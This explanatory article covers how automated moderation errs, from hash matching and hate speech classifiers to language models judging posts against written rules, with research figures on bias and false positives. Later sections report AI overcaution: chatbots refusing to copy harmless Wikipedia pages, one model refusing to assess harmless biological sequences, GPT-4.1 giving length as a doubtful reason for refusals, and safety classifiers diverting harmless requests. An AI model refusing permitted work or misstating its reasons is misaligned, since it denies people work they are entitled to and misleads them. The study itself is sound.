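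The researchers attributed the imbalances mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use the system, which major record labels use more effectively than independent ones. According to TorrentFreak, only 7,626 rights holders had access in 2025, and 4,454 of them used it. The system cannot match uploads to a recording that nobody has supplied as a reference. The two 45% figures apply to the music the researchers selected, so they do not imply that 45% of YouTube's 2.5 billion claims are wrong.

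### Material that no list contains

Matching can stop a prohibited picture only after somebody has found it, confirmed what it is and listed it, so new material passes. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, told the Commission that it had suspended 7,720 accounts in the European Union in 2023 for child sexual abuse offences. Two had shared known material and 938 had shared new material. The other 6,780 had solicited or sexually exploited a child, which may not involve a picture.

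Image generators make matching harder because each picture they produce is new. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects reports of child abuse material, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Some offenders also use the generators to alter known pictures, possibly so much that a filter with any reasonable threshold would miss them.

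### What the reported error rates measure

The Commission's report covers a temporary EU law that allows email and messaging services to search for child abuse material voluntarily. The law requires them to report their errors, which the Commission defines as false positives. Four companies gave these answers:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Automatic flags that human reviewers rejected, as a share of all automatic flags |
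| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Actions the company later reversed, as a share of all items it acted on |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Automatic flags for grooming on which moderators took no action |
| Microsoft | No rate | No rate | The company considered its data insufficient |

A fifth company, LinkedIn, reported 0% on the basis of no reversals out of no appeals.

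Meta and Google counted different things, so Meta's lower error rate in the table does not show that its filter is more accurate. Google's figure is the share of items flagged by its hash matching that reviewers found to be wrongly flagged, which means that precision was 98.86% in 2023 and 99.46% in 2024. Meta counted only the mistakes it corrected after users appealed, which leaves out wrong removals that nobody challenged. Users appealed about 254,500 of the 3.6 million items in 2023, and the Commission's figures do not show how many of the rest were harmless.

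Even within one company, the trend in errors can depend on how they are counted. Google's reviewers rejected fewer flags in 2024 than in 2023, but the number of accounts it reinstated on appeal rose from 10 to 19. These numbers are so small that neither change may mean much. Google's figures also do not separate collisions from wrong entries, which would need different remedies.

The same filter can have an error rate of 1% or of one in many millions, depending on whether its errors are divided by the number of items flagged or the number scanned. Microsoft scanned over 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and identified about 32,000 as abuse material. If 100 of those had been wrong, the company could have correctly reported an error rate of 0.3% of flagged items or of one in 117 million scanned items. The second rate would have sounded much better, although the same 100 people would have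 been falsely accused. None of the companies' error figures include the abuse material that their filters missed.

The Commission notes that Yubo's 20% and 13% refer only to new material and grooming, where the software has to judge a picture or conversation that nobody has judged before. The figures therefore do not cover file matching. Moderators may also decline to act on a conversation that is suspicious but not conclusive, so some of the cases Yubo counted as errors may have been real grooming.

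## Classifiers trained on labelled examples

A classifier learns from thousands of examples what prohibited posts tend to look like, so it can judge a post that nobody has seen before, whereas a filter that searches for listed words or known files can catch only what is already on a list. Facebook described its use of AI against extremist material as "fairly recent" in 2017, according to *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), a short history by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. Platforms began relying on such tools much more in 2020, when the pandemic suddenly reduced the number of human moderators.

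### How a rule becomes a score

Suppose the owners of a forum want to remove hateful posts. To train a classifier, they need a large number of posts with the right answer attached. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, describe where the answers came from in one widely used collection of tweets, published in 2017. With training added, the process has four steps:

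1. The makers of the collection searched Twitter, starting from 1,000 terms in an online database of hate speech.
2. At least three paid online workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, as offensive but not hateful, or as neither, and the majority decided. Of the 24,783 tweets, 1,430 came out as hateful, 19,190 as offensive and 4,163 as neither.
3. Training software shows the tweets to a model and computes a penalty for each answer, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the workers' label. A probability of 0.2 costs 1.61, and one of 0.9 costs 0.11. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this many times.
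4. The finished classifier gives any new text a score for each label, such as 0.83 for "hate speech".

Each step replaces what the forum's owners meant by "hateful" with something easier to measure. Searching by listed terms favours hate that uses those terms, and more than three-quarters of the tweets collected this way were offensive, a far higher share than in ordinary conversation. The workers' votes are then used in place of the forum's rule. The penalty depends only on those votes, so the training software cannot detect a mistaken one. The final score estimates how most of a group of three workers would have labelled a similar tweet.

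Developers usually test a classifier on labelled examples that they kept out of training. The workers who labelled the training examples also labelled these, so the test measures only how closely the classifier matches those workers' labels.

### Testing one ability at a time

A good average on such a test can also hide a complete failure on one type of post. To find such failures, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* using functional testing, a software engineering method that checks one ability at a time with cases written for the purpose. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 tests comprising 3,728 short English texts. Many of the harmless texts differ only slightly from hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" does from "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked each text, and the researchers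 kept it only if at least four agreed with its label.

The researchers ran the tests on four classifiers. Two were versions of BERT, a language model from Google, which they had trained, one on about 25,000 tweets and the other on about 100,000. The other two were commercial products, Perspective from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table shows the percentage of texts that each classifier got right in some of the tests.

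| Test, with an example | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied hate: "[Group] belong in a zoo" | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Misspelled hate: "I haet [group]" | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Harmless mention: "I live with two [group]" | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate: "No [group] deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
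| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Slurs that a group has reclaimed for itself | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| All 3,728 texts | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

The top two rows show the advantage of classifiers over word lists. Perspective caught most of the attacks that used words like "zoo" or "haet", which no sensible word list contains. It also flagged every hateful text that contained a swear word and allowed 98% of the harmless texts that contained one. A word list could not separate the two groups because they use the same swear words.

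Both versions of BERT scored about 70 out of 100 for combined precision and recall on the usual test with held-back tweets, close to the best anyone had achieved on such data. Yet both classified as hateful nearly nine in ten sentences that negate hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". Perspective had the best total but the worst result on these sentences. Its total was 76.6%, while a filter that flagged everything would score 69%, because that is the share of texts that are hateful.

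A high score on one test may not reflect ability. SiftNinja did very well on negated hate because it called almost everything harmless, including 91% of the hateful texts. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one weakness. Their texts average about nine words and have no surrounding conversation. The researchers also left out jokes, because people disagree about which ones are hateful. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages but had to drop the reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

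### Shortcuts

A classifier that flags "No Muslim deserves to die" has probably learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the labels in the training examples but has little to do with the rule it is meant to apply. Such patterns are common in training examples. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that in HateXplain, a collection of short posts, 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minority groups were labelled "hate speech". A classifier that flagged every such sentence would be right 85% of the time on those posts, but wrong nearly every time on a forum where people mention their own religion.

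In the best-known suspected case, YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's channel on 28 June 2020 during a chess podcast, calling the content "harmful and dangerous". It restored the channel within 24 hours and never gave a specific reason. Radić suspected that the phrase "black against white" had caused the block, but nobody outside YouTube knows whether a classifier was involved.

Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, tested whether a classifier could make that mistake. They collected 681,995 comments from five YouTube chess channels and ran two hate speech classifiers on them, one trained on tweets and the other on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. De Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018) had collected and labelled the Stormfront posts in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh then read 1,000 of the flagged comments.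 They judged 82.4% harmless, including one that began "White's attack on Black is brutal." They judged 11.9% hateful and could not decide about the rest.

The 82.4% is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of chess comments that were flagged. The classifier trained on tweets flagged 1.25% of all comments, and the one trained on Stormfront posts flagged 0.43%. Smaller samples from each suggest that they wrongly flagged about 1.1% and 0.35% of the comments, or roughly 7,400 and 2,400. These few mistakes outnumbered the correct flags because chess fans post so little hate speech.

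Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh suggest that words such as "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" may have triggered the flags, but they did not test this by changing the words and running the classifiers again. Hartmann and colleagues later ran such a test on words for groups of people. They took tens of thousands of sentences, replaced a word for a minority with one for the corresponding majority, and compared the scores that five commercial services gave to the two versions. Most minority words raised the score, and "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since nothing else in the sentence had changed, the word must have caused the rise.

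### What the annotators thought

The workers who label the examples can also make mistakes or disagree with the people whose posts they judge. Sap and colleagues studied this with African American English, a dialect that many African Americans speak and often write online. Some of its everyday expressions contain words that outsiders find rude. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, but gave "I saw him yesterday", which means the same thing, less than 10%.

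The researchers used software to estimate the dialect of each tweet in the collection of 24,783, and in another of about 100,000, from its vocabulary. In both collections, workers had labelled tweets in African American English as offensive or abusive more often than other tweets. The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that the workers had not called offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection marked 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in what the researchers call white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the larger collection wrongly marked 26% of African American English tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets as abusive.

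Judged by accuracy alone, the classifier trained on the smaller collection would have seemed to work better on African American English tweets, since it was right about 94.3% of them and 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. The workers had labelled most of the dialect tweets offensive, so a classifier that leaned towards "offensive" was usually right. It made many mistakes on the harmless dialect tweets, but there were too few of these to lower its accuracy much.

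These percentages are calculated as if the workers' labels were correct, so they leave out any harmless tweet that the workers mislabelled. To test whether different instructions would change the labels, Sap and colleagues asked new groups of workers to judge 1,351 tweets. With ordinary instructions, workers said 42.5% of the African American English tweets could offend somebody. The share fell to 33.1% when the instructions stated the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race.

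The experiment shows that the instructions affect the labels, but not which labels are right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The wording of the question mattered even more than the hint about dialect. Workers given ordinary instructions said only 26.9% of the same tweets were offensive to them. Therefore, if a forum's owners don't decide whose offence counts before labelling starts, the workers will.

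Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found a systematic bias against African American English in every case.

### Languages with few good examples

Critics of automated moderation often cite a leaked Facebook figure of 77% for errors with Arabic posts about terrorism, but the fullest account of the original document attributes those errors to human moderators. EFF wrote in July 2026 that the company's algorithms had wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. The document is not public, and the fullest account is an Associated Press report based on papers from the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn published as *How Facebook's language gaps muzzle political speech* (2021). According to that report, Facebook had outsourced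 Arabic moderation largely to Moroccans, who often could not follow the language's 30 or so dialects and flagged inoffensive posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. A shorter version, MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), also attributes the errors to "the moderators".

It is also unclear whether the 77% is a share of the harmless posts moderators reviewed or of the posts they flagged. The report's wording fits the first reading better, but the figure may come from a small or unusual sample. Either way, it is not evidence of a classifier's error rate.

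One document in the same papers, however, criticised Facebook's reliance on AI filters in much of the Arab world, which had caused "a lot of false positives and a media backlash". In May 2021 Instagram, which Facebook owns, briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa. The company said its algorithms had mistaken the mosque in Jerusalem for an armed group with a similar name.

If moderators misread Egyptian Arabic, a classifier trained on their decisions will also learn to repeat their mistakes. EFF cites a 2025 report from the Center for Democracy and Technology that found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili datasets, partly because companies had hired few annotators who speak those languages. Datasets may also contain the wrong kind of text. The Middle East Institute, a research centre in Washington, notes that language software has mostly learned from the standard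 Arabic of newspapers, while people post in dialect.

Hiring fluent annotators would not settle every label. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and asked ten Arab annotators to judge each one against Facebook's own rules. About 60% of the judgements found no violation. This figure is not an error rate, because users volunteered the posts and software may not have removed them. But it suggests that a classifier trained on these annotators' labels would behave quite differently from Facebook's moderation.

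Filters mostly fail by missing content they should catch where examples are scarcest. According to the Associated Press, Facebook had no bank of slurs and code words for Dari and Pashto, the main languages of Afghanistan, and could not build filters without one. In *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, Kissane quotes a leaked estimate that the company acted on 0.23% of hate speech in Afghanistan.

Users rarely see differences in accuracy between languages, because companies tend to publish one figure for all languages. The Middle East Institute found that Facebook ran hate speech classifiers in more than 40 languages without giving a success rate for any of them. The European Union's Digital Services Act now makes the largest platforms report accuracy by language, but only for the official languages of member states. Haj Taleb (2026) argues in *Making the Digital Service Act Work in Arabic* for adding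 Arabic, which about five million people in the EU speak.

### Events too rare to learn from

Some events are so rare that no language has enough examples to train a classifier. On 15 March 2019 a terrorist broadcast his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook's classifiers did not flag the video. Fewer than 200 people watched live and none of them reported it, so Facebook learned of it from the police.

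Facebook gave its explanation within a week, in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* by Rosen, the vice-president in charge of the matter. He wrote that a classifier needs many thousands of examples, which Facebook had for nudity and terrorist propaganda, but it had hardly any for live broadcasts of mass shootings. Many people also stream video games that show shootings from the shooter's point of view. If the software flagged thousands of these streams, Rosen argued, reviewers could overlook the one real attack among them.

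More footage of real attacks would ease the shortage of examples, but a classifier would still have to distinguish that footage from games designed to look realistic. It would also have to be extremely reliable, because videos of games far outnumber videos of attacks. Rosen was defending his own company's failure, but the reasoning holds for any service that carries both kinds of video.

Once people had identified the video, Facebook could match copies against it, and it blocked 1.2 million copies at upload in the first day. Facebook removed another 300,000 after they were uploaded. Users had filmed their screens or re-cut the footage, which produced more than 800 visually distinct versions. Facebook detected some of these by comparing the soundtrack.

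### Commercial services in 2024

Developers have known about most of these faults since at least 2019. Hartmann and colleagues checked whether the faults persisted by sending about five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. They used collections with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table shows the errors on three of these collections.

| Service | Harmless long comments flagged | Harmless short posts flagged | Implied hate missed |
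|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 55% |

Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless texts in one collection and 42.3% in another, so an accuracy figure for a service means little unless readers know which texts it was tested on. Some services were also far less accurate on texts about particular groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, only half of which were hateful.

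The researchers read 928 false positives from two of their collections to see what kinds of mistake the classifiers made. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group made up between 6% (Perspective) and 27% (Microsoft) of the false positives. Posts that argued against hate accounted for 6% to 9%, reclaimed slurs for up to 10% and dialect for 1% to 7%. The researchers also thought that 2% to 13% of the false positives were in fact hateful, so the labels themselves are unreliable.

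All of these faults were therefore still present in 2024, but it is hard to tell how much they had shrunk. The dialect figure is a share of all mistakes, so it can't be compared with the 46% that Sap and colleagues found among harmless tweets in African American English. Negated hate made up at most 5% of the false positives, which might mean that the services could by then handle negation or that the collections contained few such sentences. Running HateCheck again on the same services would have helped settle this. The companies may have changed their services since then.

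### Whether more data would help

Collecting more examples does not correct labelling bias, though it is a common reply to these findings. Suppose annotators call 43% of the harmless posts in some dialect offensive. A classifier trained on 100 of those harmless posts might estimate that share at anywhere between about 33% and 53%. With 10,000 posts, the estimate would fall between 42% and 44%. The extra data brings the classifier closer to the annotators' biased judgments. New instructions or different annotators would help more.

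More training data can stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut if it includes examples where the shortcut fails. A classifier that has seen thousands of harmless chess comments has less reason to treat "black" and "attack" as signs of hate. Simply adding more tweets may not help. In the HateCheck tests, the version of BERT trained on four times as many tweets did slightly worse overall. It handled harmless mentions of groups much better, but it correctly classified only 37% of the test texts that named disabled people, hateful and harmless together, compared with 71% for the version trained on fewer tweets. The makers of the two collections also found and labelled their tweets differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it does show how much depends on what a collection contains. Röttger and colleagues recommend adding examples of negated hate, reclaimed slurs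 and condemnations of hate, and warn that these additions may introduce new biases.

The 2024 results suggest that companies make too few such additions or none at all. By 2018, researchers had described how classifiers treat the word "gay" as a sign of hate, and Hartmann and colleagues were surprised that developers had apparently not corrected this. Companies also cannot collect examples of words that people have not yet invented. The services often missed hateful posts that used an unfamiliar or altered name for their target, and such names accounted for 15% of the hateful posts that Amazon's service let through.

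## Language models that judge content against written rules

To change what a classifier removes, its owners usually have to collect new labelled examples and retrain it. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text and can follow written instructions, so a service can skip this work by giving the model a rule in plain English and asking whether a post breaks it.

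### How a rule becomes a verdict

The service sends the model a prompt with three parts: the rule, the item to judge and the form the answer should take. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a typical prompt for posts on the social network Bluesky. They told the model to act as a moderator and decide whether a post was rude. They then gave it Bluesky's one-sentence definition of rudeness and the post, and asked for "yes" or "no".

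The model computes a probability for each word it could write next. If "yes" gets 0.7 and "no" gets 0.3, the model will normally answer "yes", and the service's software then hides the post or sends it to a person for review. Some services also ask the model for reasons, or use the probability as a score.

Editing the rule is easy. The owners of the family marketplace that banned weapons, for example, could exempt museums by adding a sentence to the prompt, and the model would receive the new rule with the next post. But the model picked up ideas about what is harmful during training, and it may apply those instead of the rule. The owners may not notice, because both lead to the same decision on most posts.

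### One sentence, two correct verdicts

The difference shows when two rules require opposite verdicts on the same text. Suppose a news site uses one model for two jobs, each with its own rule. The first rule is "Flag text about death or serious injury, so that no advertisement appears beside it." The second is "Flag text that gives practical instructions for something dangerous."

Suppose a reporter writes, "Three campers died after lighting a barbecue inside their tent." The model should flag this sentence under the advertising rule, because a camping shop would not want its advert beside it. The model should allow it under the instructions rule, because the sentence reports an accident without teaching anyone how to cause one. It should do the opposite with a cheerful household tip to mix bleach with vinegar, which releases a poisonous gas.

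| Text | Advertising rule | Instructions rule |
|---|---|---|
| Report of the campers' deaths | Flag | Allow |
| Tip to mix bleach with vinegar | Allow | Flag |

A model that ignored both rules and flagged any text that sounded grim would flag the report under both rules and allow the tip under both. It would get two of the four verdicts right, or 50%, but it would get one wrong for each text. A test of rule-following therefore has to score the two verdicts on each text as a pair.

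### How closely verdicts follow the rule

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, ran such a test. They gave four models the same texts under three rules, one at a time:

- The appearance rule forbids text in which offensive or otherwise sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. It allows mild or passing ones.
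- The intention rule forbids text whose author expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour.
- The demonstration rule forbids text that gives practical guidance, or details specific enough to copy. It allows text that only asks for such guidance.

The texts came from four existing collections, which had no separate labels for each rule, so the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, score every text from 0 to 10 on six properties, such as how far the text sets out steps to follow. Fixed formulas turned the scores into the verdict treated as correct for each rule. Five people then labelled 200 of the texts. Their majority verdict matched the formulas' verdict for 82% of texts under the appearance rule, 84% under the intention rule and 98% under the demonstration rule.

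The models did worst when the intention and demonstration rules required different verdicts. The table shows how often each model got both verdicts right in those cases.

| Model | Online comments | Social media posts | OpenAI's moderation test set | Conversations with chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 39% | 53% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28% | 22% | 38% | 6% |
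| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 29% | 24% | 15% |

Random guessing would get both verdicts right 25% of the time, and giving the same verdict under both rules would never get both right. Many of these scores are near or below 25%, so the models often gave the same verdict under both rules. For example, Llama flagged the question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" under both. The question suggests a harmful intention, but it contains no guidance, and the demonstration rule in the prompt explicitly allowed mere requests.

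The very low scores for chatbot conversations should be read with some caution. Even when both rules required the same verdict, the models got both right for only 24% to 59% of these texts, while the three larger models got both right for 83% to 99% of the texts in the other three collections. The formulas may suit conversations less well. Any two of the five annotators also gave the same verdict only about 70% of the time under the appearance and intention rules, so more precise wording might have helped the models too.

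Although GPT-5.2 judged 91% of the online comments correctly under the intention rule, it caught only 33% of the comments that broke the rule. Under the appearance rule, all four models made the opposite mistake, often flagging mild or joking language that the rule allowed.

### Models that lean one way

Some models flag too much or too little across many kinds of content. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured this by combining seven existing safety tests into one set of about 1,400 English items, roughly half of them harmful. The items include insults, descriptions of immoral acts and requests to a chatbot. Hu gave every general-purpose model the same instruction to answer (A) to flag the item or (B) to leave it alone.

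| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | 19% |

All but the last are small models that anyone can download and run, and larger models may behave differently. Llama-3.1-8B flagged a person's remark that coming out to their parents was hard and freeing. OLMo-2-7B allowed the statement that disabled children should not attend public schools, which is hostile but contains no slur.

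If 50 of 1,000 forum posts were harmful, Llama would wrongly flag about 806 posts and miss four harmful ones, so people checking every flag would still have to read most of the forum. OLMo would wrongly flag about 93 posts and miss 27 harmful ones. Missing that many might be tolerable on a hobby forum where members report abuse, but hardly in a chat room for children.

Hu compared six general-purpose open models and calculates that OLMo's errors do the least damage overall when at most 5% of content is harmful, unless a missed harmful item is much worse than a false alarm. But in 1,000 posts, 50 of them harmful, OLMo would still make about 120 errors, while a filter that flagged nothing would make only 50. If both kinds of error were equally bad, the owners would do better with no filter. Most owners install one because they think missing a threat is worse than wrongly flagging a joke, and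 they need to decide how much worse before they can compare models.

Whether a model flags too much or too little can also depend on trivial details of the prompt. When Hu swapped the answer letters, so that (B) meant "flag", the main type of error reversed in four of the 12 combinations of model and test. All four involved Gemma or OLMo, so OLMo's reluctance to flag may partly be a preference for one of the letters. Rewording the instruction while keeping the same letters changed the main type of error in only one of the 12.

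Sending doubtful cases to human reviewers helps only if the model is less certain when it is wrong. If reviewers took the half of the items that Gemma was least certain about, its error rate would fall from 17% on all items to 8% on the rest. OLMo's would fall only from 32% to 25%, because it was often confidently wrong.

Hu also tested four "guards", language models trained specifically for moderation. On average, they flagged fewer harmless items than the general-purpose models did, but Google's ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful ones. Its built-in policy covers only four types of harm, so some of these misses were correct under that policy. The general-purpose models received no detailed policy, so their results mainly show what each model treats as harmful by default.

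### Results on real posts

Larger and newer models did much better on Bluesky posts. Chou and colleagues tested seven models, three of which can run on a single consumer graphics card, on posts that Bluesky's moderators had labelled rude, intolerant or threatening, and on unlabelled posts. Two of the researchers judged the rude and unlabelled posts for rudeness themselves. Where they agreed with the moderators, the models caught 95% to 98% of the rude posts and wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of the others.

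Posts on which three human judgements agree are probably easier to judge. Across the full rudeness test, the models agreed with Bluesky on 84% to 91% of posts, close to the 83% to 92% agreement among the humans. For intolerance and threats, the models wrongly flagged at most 2% of posts but usually missed more than that, and one commercial model caught only 72% of the posts it should have flagged.

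Some posts in the study also got no verdict from the model, for two reasons. The open model gpt-oss-20b reached the length limit while still reasoning about 43 posts in the rudeness test, and the researchers left those posts out. Microsoft hosted three of the commercial models, and its own content filter for incoming prompts blocked 130 to 324 posts per model in each test. Chou and colleagues counted every block as a "yes", so the results for these models partly measure Microsoft's filter. A service whose software treated a missing answer as "no violation" would let all of these posts through.

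### False positives without offensive words

Language models also wrongly flag comments that contain nothing offensive. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, found that about half of the false positives from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, contained no offensive terms. The false-positive rate was lower for such comments than for those with offensive terms, but such comments were far more common. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, classified "Yes you are." as toxic.

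The researchers suspected that the models were filling in missing context. They asked three models to describe who had probably written each short comment and in what situation, then used software to measure how strongly each description related to various topics. Descriptions for wrongly flagged comments were more strongly related to politics, debate and conspiracy theories than those for correctly allowed comments. But a model could describe a political situation when asked for one without having relied on it when flagging the comment.

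In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of topic directly by adding a short introduction to each of 5,000 harmless comments that presented the comment as part of a discussion. Compared with a neutral introduction, one about politics raised the false-positive rate by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The largest rise was about 1.2 points, or 58 more comments wrongly flagged out of 5,000, when the introduction mentioned Republicans. Topic therefore affects verdicts, but it accounts for only a small part of these models' false positives.

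When Wang and colleagues asked models why a harmless comment was toxic, the typical explanation was that the comment probably came from someone trying to belittle another person. This explanation fits almost any comment, so a user who wanted to appeal would learn little from it.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and this can interfere with moderation. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models had to screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 94 of them, including 37 harmless ones. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Error rates based only on the sequences a model assessed would leave out these refusals.

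Chatbots also refuse ordinary requests. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked several models to copy 3,121 Wikipedia pages on subjects such as religion, policing and abortion. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and the newer GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but about 31% of the pages on topics politically sensitive in China.

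GPT-4.1's higher refusal rate may have little to do with sensitive subjects. It gave the length of the text as the reason for about 70% of its refusals, compared with 5% for GPT-5. Without those refusals, both models would have refused just over 1% of the pages. The stated reason is doubtful, because GPT-4.1 refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long but copied longer pages more than 380 times over the repeated rounds of testing.

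OpenAI also offers a separate moderation classifier, which flagged 2.4% of the same pages. More than four-fifths of its flags were for violence, including one for a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and their daughter. In its description of the classifier, OpenAI treats neutral accounts of violence as acceptable, so this looks like a failure to apply the policy as intended.

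Refusal rates sometimes changed without announcement. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's rate for abortion rose from zero to 20%, but this was only two pages. Chance can also affect a single attempt. When Dai and colleagues repeated one request 100 times, GPT-4.1 refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had copied the page before. It always refused a page on the history of abortion and never refused one on skilled workers. The researchers concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased. They noted that Texas was debating a law on abortion pills that week, but had no evidence that this was the cause.

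### Safety classifiers in front of a model

A company can also put separate classifiers in front of its main model. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that send requests about some risky topics to a less capable model. Anthropic said the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

The share of requests that the classifiers divert to the older model depends heavily on what people ask. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the older model passed 17.6% of the tasks diverted to it. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the classifiers diverted roughly 15% of the tasks.

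According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5 at launch because it feared that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. In August it reduced the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. To do this, staff first rewrote the classifier's written rules to allow more harmless uses, then produced new training examples from them and retrained the classifier, which took several weeks.

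The 5% and 85% figures both count every diverted request, including those the company meant to divert, so neither is a false-positive rate. They also don't show how many of the requests still diverted were harmless. If diverted requests fell from 1,000 to 150, the remaining 150 could include 140 harmless requests or ten.

Anthropic has also used "false positive" in two senses. The August announcement counts harmless requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution because they fall within a safety margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which seems to exclude requests blocked on purpose. Under the second definition, a company could widen its margin and block more harmless requests without increasing its false positives.

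The system card reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, another Anthropic model. The underlying model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. In this product, the classifiers block most of the harmless requests that fail, so training the model to refuse less would do little for most affected users.

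Text that users did not write can trigger the classifiers. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks also cover files, web search results and anything else the model reads. It tells users to expect frequent diversions even for routine cybersecurity work. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything. It does so in three categories, including biology, where it says its false-positive rates are lowest, so a user may pay for a harmless request that the classifier blocked by mistake.

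## Thresholds, rare violations and the measurement of error

A filter that flags only one harmless post in 200 sounds reliable. But if only one post in 200 breaks the rules, about half of the filter's flags will be wrong even if it catches nearly every violation. This applies to word lists, hash matching, classifiers and language models alike. Four measures are needed to explain it:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of all posts that break the rules before any filtering.
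- Recall, *r*, is the share of rule-breaking posts that the filter catches.
- The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless posts that the filter flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really broke the rules.

Out of *N* posts, *pN* break the rules and the filter catches *rpN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* posts are harmless, and the filter flags *f*(1 − *p*)*N* of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, so *N* cancels out:

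precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a forum receives 10 million posts, and 50,000 of them (0.5%) break its rules. Its classifier scores every post, and the owners are choosing between two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Violations caught | 45,000 | 35,000 |
| Violations missed | 5,000 | 15,000 |
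| Harmless posts flagged | 49,750 | 4,975 |
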